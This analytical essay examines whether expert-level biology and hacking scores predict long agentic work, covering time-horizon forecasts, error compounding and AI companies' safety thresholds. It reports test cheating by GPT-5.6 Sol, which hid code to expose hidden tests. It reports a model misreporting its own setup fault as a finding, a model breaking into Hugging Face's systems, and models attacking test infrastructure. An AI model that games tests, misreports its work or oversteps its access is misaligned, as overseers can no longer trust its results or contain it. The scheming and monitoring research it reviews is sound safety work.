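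The test was also easier than forecasting, because Ho and colleagues picked the 60% at random and the line could be fitted to newer models than those it was tested on. Their 38 benchmarks included agentic ones such as SWE-bench Verified, so the result doesn't show how well exams alone would predict agentic scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports that the pace of capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, close to the acceleration that Kwa and colleagues found in time horizons. The two results may not be independent evidence, however. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that researchers design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so a shared measurement flaw could produce the acceleration in both.

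### Time horizon forecasts and their outcomes

Predictions for new models have been much less accurate than one might expect from an *R*² of 0.85. According to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict horizons of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR's estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and, according to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. Both predictions were a little over half of METR's estimate.

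Some of the error may be in the measurements. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, which runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible prediction, including the 2.6 hours predicted here. METR also changed its task suite in early 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake that March, after the GPT-5.2 figure came out.

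A statistician tried the same approach with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes benchmarks the company doesn't publish. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an *R*² above 0.99 for past models' 50% horizons. It predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The predicted 50% horizon was too long to check with METR's tasks. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so that prediction was about 77% too high.

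The follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, notes that METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's index score was for the version it launched in April. AISI had found that the two versions differed substantially in hacking ability, so a similar gap in software skill is plausible. The forecast for the launch version was also unstable. Its predicted 80% horizon fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours when Anthropic recalculated the index with 11 benchmarks instead of 25.

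Two models released at the same time can also differ greatly in time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's first estimates as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was no better than its predecessor on this measure. Irregular had also found the model far weaker at long hacking scenarios than at short tasks, so its scores on short hacking tasks were a poor guide to its performance on long work in both hacking and software.

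Even a correct forecast of a model's horizon would not show which tasks the model can do. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate implied by its horizon is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks had close to a 50% chance of success.

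### Tests meant to give early warning

PACE and the time horizon forecasts fit their predictions to scores that a number of models had already received on the target. Safety testers often lack such scores. A precursor evaluation tests a simpler skill that should give warning before a more dangerous one appears, so it has to work before there are any scores on the dangerous skill to fit.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a retrospective check of such tests. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of whether an agent can reason about its own situation and about what other people know. It treated these abilities as precursors to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users. Seven months later, it published direct tests for scheming, which gave an agent a goal that conflicted with what its developers or users wanted.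 Both sets came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

The laboratory ran 22 models 100 times on each test. Scores on the precursors correlated with a measure of general capability at 0.82, and scores on the scheming tests correlated with it at 0.41. The second correlation was not statistically significant. With 22 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.71, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong.

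If the precursor and scheming tests had only general capability in common, the correlation between them would be the product of these two figures, 0.82 × 0.41, or about 0.34. The precursors would then explain only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. To predict better, they would have had to measure something specific to scheming.

Apollo Research found low predictive power overall. It also looked for pairs of thresholds that could serve as an alarm, so that no model below the precursor threshold would score above the scheming threshold. The pairs that rarely missed a model were often almost trivial, such as one that only had to catch scheming scores above 0.85. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

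The easy precursors were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Making a precursor harder made it a worse measure of the skill it was supposed to detect, because hard precursors often depended on a single unexpected insight, and even very capable models scored zero if they missed it. Some models did better on the hard scheming tests than on the hard precursors, so the warning would have come too late or not at all.

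The scheming tests measure propensity as well as capability, which weakens the study as evidence against the third premise. A model that could scheme but doesn't will score low, and this by itself would weaken the correlation with any capability test. Refusals can weaken predictions from biology and hacking scores in the same way. The laboratory also describes its analysis as less rigorous than a published paper. It recommends testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible, and building precursors only where direct testing isn't possible.

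### Biology and hacking scores as predictors

Prediction has worked best when it drew on many tests, or on questions chosen because they still separated strong models, and when forecasters already had agentic scores for similar models in similar scaffolds. It has worked worst for models more advanced than those in the existing data, and for a target that depended on what models were inclined to do. A safety team that infers general agentic capability from one expert-level score has a weak basis for doing so, because the score covers a single domain, the model may be unlike earlier ones, and the team has no scores for projects like moving a company's accounts.

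None of these studies predicted agentic scores from biology or hacking scores alone. PACE's 19 non-agentic benchmarks include no dangerous-capability evaluations, and Pimpale and colleagues used Cybench only as a score to predict. The closest guide is the median *R*² of 0.62 for single benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' study. A virology test might do about as well across old and new models, since a science exam did somewhat better. It would still be unclear how well the test works among current models, nearly all of which outscore the experts.

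The survey that Epoch AI analysed is weak evidence that biology skill can progress differently from agentic skill. The median respondent was almost exactly right about RE-Bench, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But giving a 30% chance to one event that then happened isn't a bad miss, and the rating reflects OpenAI's decision as well as its models' abilities.

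A direct test would take fairly little work because many of the scores already exist. Researchers could take the models that have both a VCT score and a METR time horizon, fit a line to those released before a certain date, and predict the horizons of the later ones. They could do the same with hacking scores, after removing the cyber tasks from METR's suite. They would then need to compare the results with predictions from release date alone. If adding the VCT score made those predictions no more accurate, a safety team could learn no more about a model's capacity for long agentic work from an expert-level virology result than from its release date.

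## From agentic benchmarks to long, open-ended work

The fourth premise is that success on agentic benchmarks carries over to long real work. Even a perfect forecast of a model's benchmark score would not show that it does. Most benchmark tasks take a person minutes or hours, while moving a company's accounts takes weeks. A longer task gives a model more chances to make mistakes, so an error rate that barely lowers a benchmark score could ruin a long project.

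### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ, and the number of steps at which the model has even odds is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps has even odds of finishing a 69-step task, while one that succeeds at 99.9% has even odds of finishing 693 steps. On a benchmark of ten-step tasks, they would score 90% and 99%, a gap of only nine points, although the second model can work ten times as long. If the accounts project took 2,000 steps, the second model would have a 14% chance of finishing it and the first would have almost none. A 90% chance would require a model that makes about one mistake in 19,000 steps.

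Most mistakes don't ruin a task if someone notices them in time. If a model repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, only the rest do damage:

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can complete about as many steps without an unrepaired mistake as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Both have even odds of reaching about 693 steps. But a model has to notice a mistake to repair it. A failed command on a cyber range usually produces an error message, whereas a supplier who is paid twice may say nothing. If the first model made mistakes at the same rate in bookkeeping but repaired only half of them, it would have even odds of reaching about 138 steps.

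### Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's measure of task length. Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% time horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life:

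$$p_{\text{success}} = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task, it has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the half-life:

$$\frac{h_p}{h} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be one sixty-ninth of it. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would manage tasks of 39 minutes at 80% reliability, but only tasks of less than two minutes at 99%.

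METR's measurements show a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord thought this was close enough to a third, given the noise in the data. But METR later reported that each doubling of task length typically multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, the 80% horizon is only about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

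People also depart from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would then predict success on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same curve. For example, suppose two workers have constant failure rates, one with a half-life of one hour and the other of eight. Their average success rate falls to 50% at about 2.4 hours, so a constant rate would predict 10% at eight hours. The true average is 25%, nearly all of it from the better worker.

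### Failure rates that fall

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*:

$$p_{\text{success}} = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further an agent has got. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The newer models had longer horizons, but their *k* had hardly changed. Here is what the formula gives for three workers with the same 50% horizon:

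| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Three weeks of bookkeeping is about 120 working hours, ten times the horizon of a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time. If the model's failure rate is constant over time, it has almost no chance of finishing the project. Hamilton's curve gives it a small chance, and a person with the same horizon would have three times that chance.

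A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes. It could also mean that some tasks suit an agent better than others, and that an agent still going after several hours is probably working on one that suits it. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which fits the second explanation. In that case, the 6% is an average over projects that the model would nearly always finish and many more that it would nearly always fail, and a company would need to know which kind of project its accounts are.

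A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* disputes the idea that every step has to go right, arguing that software, hacking and science aren't a series of sequential steps and comparing them to adding things to a house. Many of the steps in the accounts project are separate. If a model enters 1,000 invoices and gets 99% of them right, an accountant could correct the ten wrong entries, and the other 990 are still usable. METR tries to keep this sort of work out of its measure by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its idea of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

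We can't learn much from these curves about very high reliability, which a company would presumably want for its payments. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon on Hamilton's is a twentieth as long. More data would be expensive to collect. A model with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so 300 straight passes would be barely enough to show that a model is at least that reliable, and only for tasks of that length and kind.

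### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether METR's software results held in other domains. The researchers used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and ran no new experiments. Where a benchmark had scores for single tasks, or for easy and hard subsets, they fitted the usual time-horizon curve. Where it had only one overall percentage, they assumed the typical slope from the software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage. On METR's own suite, this shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's.

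The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent works with websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. At that pace, a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for one that doubles every four months.

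The gap in computer use gives reason for caution in inferring office skills from hacking skills. The same generation of models could handle an hour or more of programming but only a minute or two of clicking through programs, and much bookkeeping is done in programs. Poor tools may partly explain the gap. The designers of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the low scores on WebArena, the other benchmark, because agents there could read a page's underlying structure.

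For some tasks, length is the wrong measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these figures would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about a long video takes few more steps to answer than a question about a short one, so this horizon would not measure the ability to do sustained work. The best models also did almost as well on slow science questions as on quick ones, so their science horizons are doubtful too.

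METR warns that the estimates are noisy, and that models are easy to train on benchmark tasks because the tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. The comparison mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Computer use has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These are the models' own working times in a simulation, so they don't give a horizon to compare with the 2025 figures. Still, the newer agents complete most of their tasks in ordinary programs, where an earlier one kept missing buttons.

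### METR's horizons in 2026

Time horizons on software tasks have meanwhile grown beyond what METR's test can reliably measure, and METR marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Some successes on long tasks also aren't legitimate. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model in the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

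The treatment of these attempts largely determines the result, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest is no guide to the accounts project, because obtaining a hidden test takes skill, and is even a kind of hacking, but a real set of books has no hidden test to obtain. The nearest equivalent would be inventing an entry to make two balances agree, which would look like success until an auditor checked the entry.

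The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The fast growth of horizons is therefore much more certain than the length of task a given model can do.

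METR also points out that its two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new hire or outside contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so a company comparing a model with its own bookkeeper should expect less than the model's time horizon suggests.

### Work that people judge

A script scores most of the tasks behind these horizons. In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. The difference can be large on benchmarks of paid work.

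The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes only if a client would accept its work. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase comes from better scaffolds.

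GPT-5.5 had outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and finished the cyber range The Last Ones, but it fell far short of being able to do most freelance projects. Its low score may not be due to poor planning, though. Many of the projects involve 3D models, audio or animation, and a model can fail them because it draws badly.

Pass rates are higher on more ordinary tasks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, 31.7% of 1,463 runs by 19 model configurations passed. A pass required an overall score of at least 85% and a score of at least 3 out of 5 on every component of the work. Without the component rule, only five more runs would have passed, so nearly all the failed runs scored below 85% overall.

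### Epoch AI's study of its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task.

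The researchers stress that a 65% result is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the other 35%, which may be the harder part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. It was capable of each individual step, but it did not suspect that its own set-up was at fault, and there was no prompt in the environment to make it do so.

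The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that required judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

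The test has no passes partly because Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, a practice that will always make models look unready. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65% on the work tasks, and Lee gives their index scores as 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model improved by 17 percentage points at this work, while OpenAI's did not improve.

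Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, offers a possible reason. According to this review, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Benchmark questions spell out the task, so this weakness would hardly affect the index.

But a few kinds of task at one research organisation can't establish which model is better at real work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields including law, finance, biology and cybersecurity, despite its poor results in software engineering. The order of the two models depends on the field of work, which makes it hard to infer from a general index and harder still from a virology score alone.

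### Consistency on easy questions

Long work also consists largely of easy steps that a model has to get right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

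Compounding may account for most of that drop. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 89%. All five models evidently had the ability, since each got at least one of four attempts right in every family, but they didn't use it reliably.

Models slip less often in everyday use than on these questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the mistake would look absurd to a person. The models also had no tools and no chance to check their answers, so an agent that checks its work might do better. The kind of mistake may matter more than the rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. If a model misreads a number on a scanned invoice, thinking for longer may not correct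 the error.

### What the longest successes have in common

However, models finished some very long pieces of work in 2026. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's theorem in 30 hours. A computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis followed later in November, although a mathematician guided the model part of the way. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs.

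The model could not have done any of this work if one uncorrected mistake in 69 or even 693 steps were fatal. Mistakes don't add up in these tasks because the model can find out whether a piece of work is right and can throw away a failed attempt without losing much. A proof checker rejects an invalid step at once, and a recreated program is right if it behaves like the original.

Checking and retrying can greatly increase the number of steps a model can finish. Suppose a model gets only half of its steps right, but has a perfect checker and ten tries at each step. It fails a step only if all ten tries fail, so it completes each step 99.9% of the time and has even odds of finishing about 700 steps in a row. With 20 tries per step, it has even odds of finishing about 700,000.

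An imperfect checker removes most of this advantage. If a check wrongly accepts a share *m* of bad attempts and the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is good is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}$$

With *p* at 50% and a checker that misses one bad attempt in 20, *q* is 95%. The model then has even odds of finishing only 14 steps, and extra tries won't help, because the remaining errors are ones the checker misses. In open-ended work, the model often checks its own work, and it will do this poorly if it prefers its own output to better human work, as the models in Epoch AI's study did.

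This would explain why the best models can produce enormous proofs and still fail at planning a research project. METR (2026) drew a similar distinction in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

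Hacking is much more like the proofs than the accounts project. An exploit either works or doesn't, and on an undefended range a model loses almost nothing by trying again. Strong results on cyber ranges are therefore good evidence that a model can do other long work with a reliable check and easy retries, but much weaker evidence about work that has neither. Laboratory biology falls in between. An experiment shows whether a method worked, but it may take a week and use up the materials.

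People can also restructure a project so that the model can check its work and try again. For example, a company could run its old and new accounting systems side by side for a month and have the model explain every difference before the new system makes any payments. The model would still have to recognise when both systems contained the same mistake.

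## What domain-by-domain safety thresholds assume

AI companies use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide how strongly to guard a model, and most of their rules deal with one domain at a time. For a domain such as biology, a company sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability dangerous enough that its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Nobody can safely test whether a terrorist could build a working weapon with a model's help, so the company chooses substitute tests and a score that would suggest the model has that ability. If the model reaches the score, the company adds the safeguards for that domain.

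In its simplest form, the rule for a domain *d* is

$$s_d \ge \tau_d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{add the safeguards for } d$$

where *s*_d is the model's score and *τ*_d is the threshold. No other domain's score appears in the rule. An expert-level virology result changes what the company does about biology and nothing else.

A rule like this assumes only that a company can manage each danger by looking at the tests for that danger, even if the underlying skills are related. This is often reasonable, because different dangers need different safeguards. The change log of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an example from 2025. The danger from a model that helps with weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using it without safeguards, while the danger from a model that automates AI research came mainly from the model itself sabotaging work inside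 the company. A filter that blocks virology questions would reduce the first danger but not the second.

Domain-by-domain safety thresholds assume that the risk in each domain can be judged from that domain's tests alone. This assumption fails when harm requires a combination of skills that no single domain's tests cover. For example, a model that is fairly good at hacking and extremely good at planning could be more dangerous than its hacking score suggests.

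### From levels to separate thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to treating capability as one thing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The term "AI Safety Level" originally applied to models as well as safeguards, so each model had a single level, which works well if dangerous skills rise together.

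In October 2024, Anthropic began applying its "AI Safety Level" label only to safeguards, so that it could match them to specific capabilities instead of broad classes of model. Five months later, it dropped a commitment to define each level's tests in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That reason fits Epoch AI's data, which imply a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmarks in different categories. Strong models are usually strong in several domains, but a model can easily be past one threshold and well short of another.

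The 2024 revision also downgraded the threshold closest to general agentic capability. Until then, a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the levels of autonomy it first considered didn't require stronger safeguards by themselves.

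### Anthropic's current thresholds

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Here Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

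Under both thresholds, people run the project and the model supplies help or expertise, so neither requires the model to manage a long project. A model could cross both and still be unable to move a company's accounts to a new system.

Another threshold applies to misaligned AI systems, which act on goals that their developers or users didn't intend. It covers heavily used systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

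This threshold isn't tied to a domain. Autonomous, goal-directed operation is a large part of general agentic capability, but the threshold also depends on how people use the model. The same model could exceed it at a company that lets it run training experiments but not at one that uses it to answer emails.

The table of thresholds has a fourth row, for automated research and development, but no row for hacking. A jump in hacking skill like Claude Mythos Preview's would therefore cross no threshold in the table, though Anthropic still restricted access to that model. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers at least the threats in the table, and Anthropic may include others.

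High scores in biology or hacking don't automatically lead to more tests of planning. Each Risk Report must assess overall risk, so its writers can consider how skills combine, but the policy leaves it to them to notice these combinations. For example, a model that can break into its developer's systems has more ways to sabotage them, but no written rule makes a high hacking score count toward the misalignment threshold.

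### OpenAI's tracked categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. These are the levels for biology and hacking:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Who runs the project |
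|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The novice |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself using laboratory equipment | The expert or the model |
| Hacking, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly the model |
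| Hacking, Critical | Develop attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | The model |

The higher levels involve more autonomy, so they are harder to separate from general agentic capability. A model can reach the High level in biology by knowing a great deal and explaining it well, but to reach the Critical level in hacking, it has to pursue a goal through many obstacles, at least on a computer. A Critical hacking result is therefore better evidence about the accounts project than a High biology result is, although the hacking may still have clearer goals and results that are easier to check.

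OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "Research Category", which has no High or Critical level, because it considered the threat models too immature. The company defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for one of the High-level harms, including tricking people when necessary. This ability is close to general agentic capability, but limited to dangerous projects.

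The framework's potential response to long-range autonomy connects the domains. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment. A high biology score can therefore raise questions about what the model might do on its own.

If a model has enough knowledge to help cause a disaster, it is worth finding out whether it could cause one alone. This link doesn't assume that biology skill brings autonomy. The report can include the argument that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and this would require evidence about autonomy rather than biology.

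However, the report isn't required for a model that plans very well but stays below High in all three categories.

OpenAI sets stricter requirements for hacking than for biology. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, while its guidelines for a High biology result mention only security and misuse. OpenAI explains that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. Managing the domains separately therefore depends on containing the model, which could fail if the model is good enough at hacking.

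### A hacking result that changed alignment work

OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026 to Astra, a model it was then developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI immediately began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Before that, it had required monitoring only for certain training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

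The hacking result was only one reason for these changes. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after that incident, so we can't tell how much it would have done in response to Astra's scores alone.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The company decided it needed safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself.

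A test of the second danger shows why OpenAI had to measure it separately. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never tried. Astra's hacking skill made any misaligned action potentially more harmful but not more likely.

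OpenAI plans to change the framework to reflect such models and the environments they work in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite is under way. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* already treats loss of control as its own risk area, defined as the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which could come from skills in almost any domain.

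### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version has levels for machine learning research and for several kinds of misuse, including weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. It also addresses instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight in pursuit of a goal. Like Anthropic's misalignment threshold, this part of the framework covers a skill that a model could use in any domain.

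Google sets the alert thresholds in its early-warning tests below the critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google responded by testing hacking more often and speeding up its work on safeguards against it. The alert had no automatic consequences for biology or planning.

How early a warning has to come depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that hacking becomes dangerous at a time horizon of *D*, that horizons double every *T* months, and that the company tests every *t* months. To warn in time, the alert has to be at a horizon no longer than

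$$a = D \times 2^{-t/T}$$

AISI estimated that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, and Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed up to six months of improvements between full assessments. With these figures, the alert has to be set at 41% of the dangerous horizon or lower. If it were set at half, a model could pass every test and still become dangerous before the next round. If the next model also arrived seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, the alert would have to be set at about 15%.

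The formula applies to warnings based on a lower level of the same skill. Tests of a different skill give less reliable warnings. Apollo Research, for example, found that its precursor tests predicted scheming poorly.

### Ruling out a dangerous skill

A company that finds no danger needs to explain why a low score means that the model is safe. Companies usually argue that any model with the dangerous skill would also pass a certain easier test. If the model fails that test even though the testers did their best to help it pass, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous skill.

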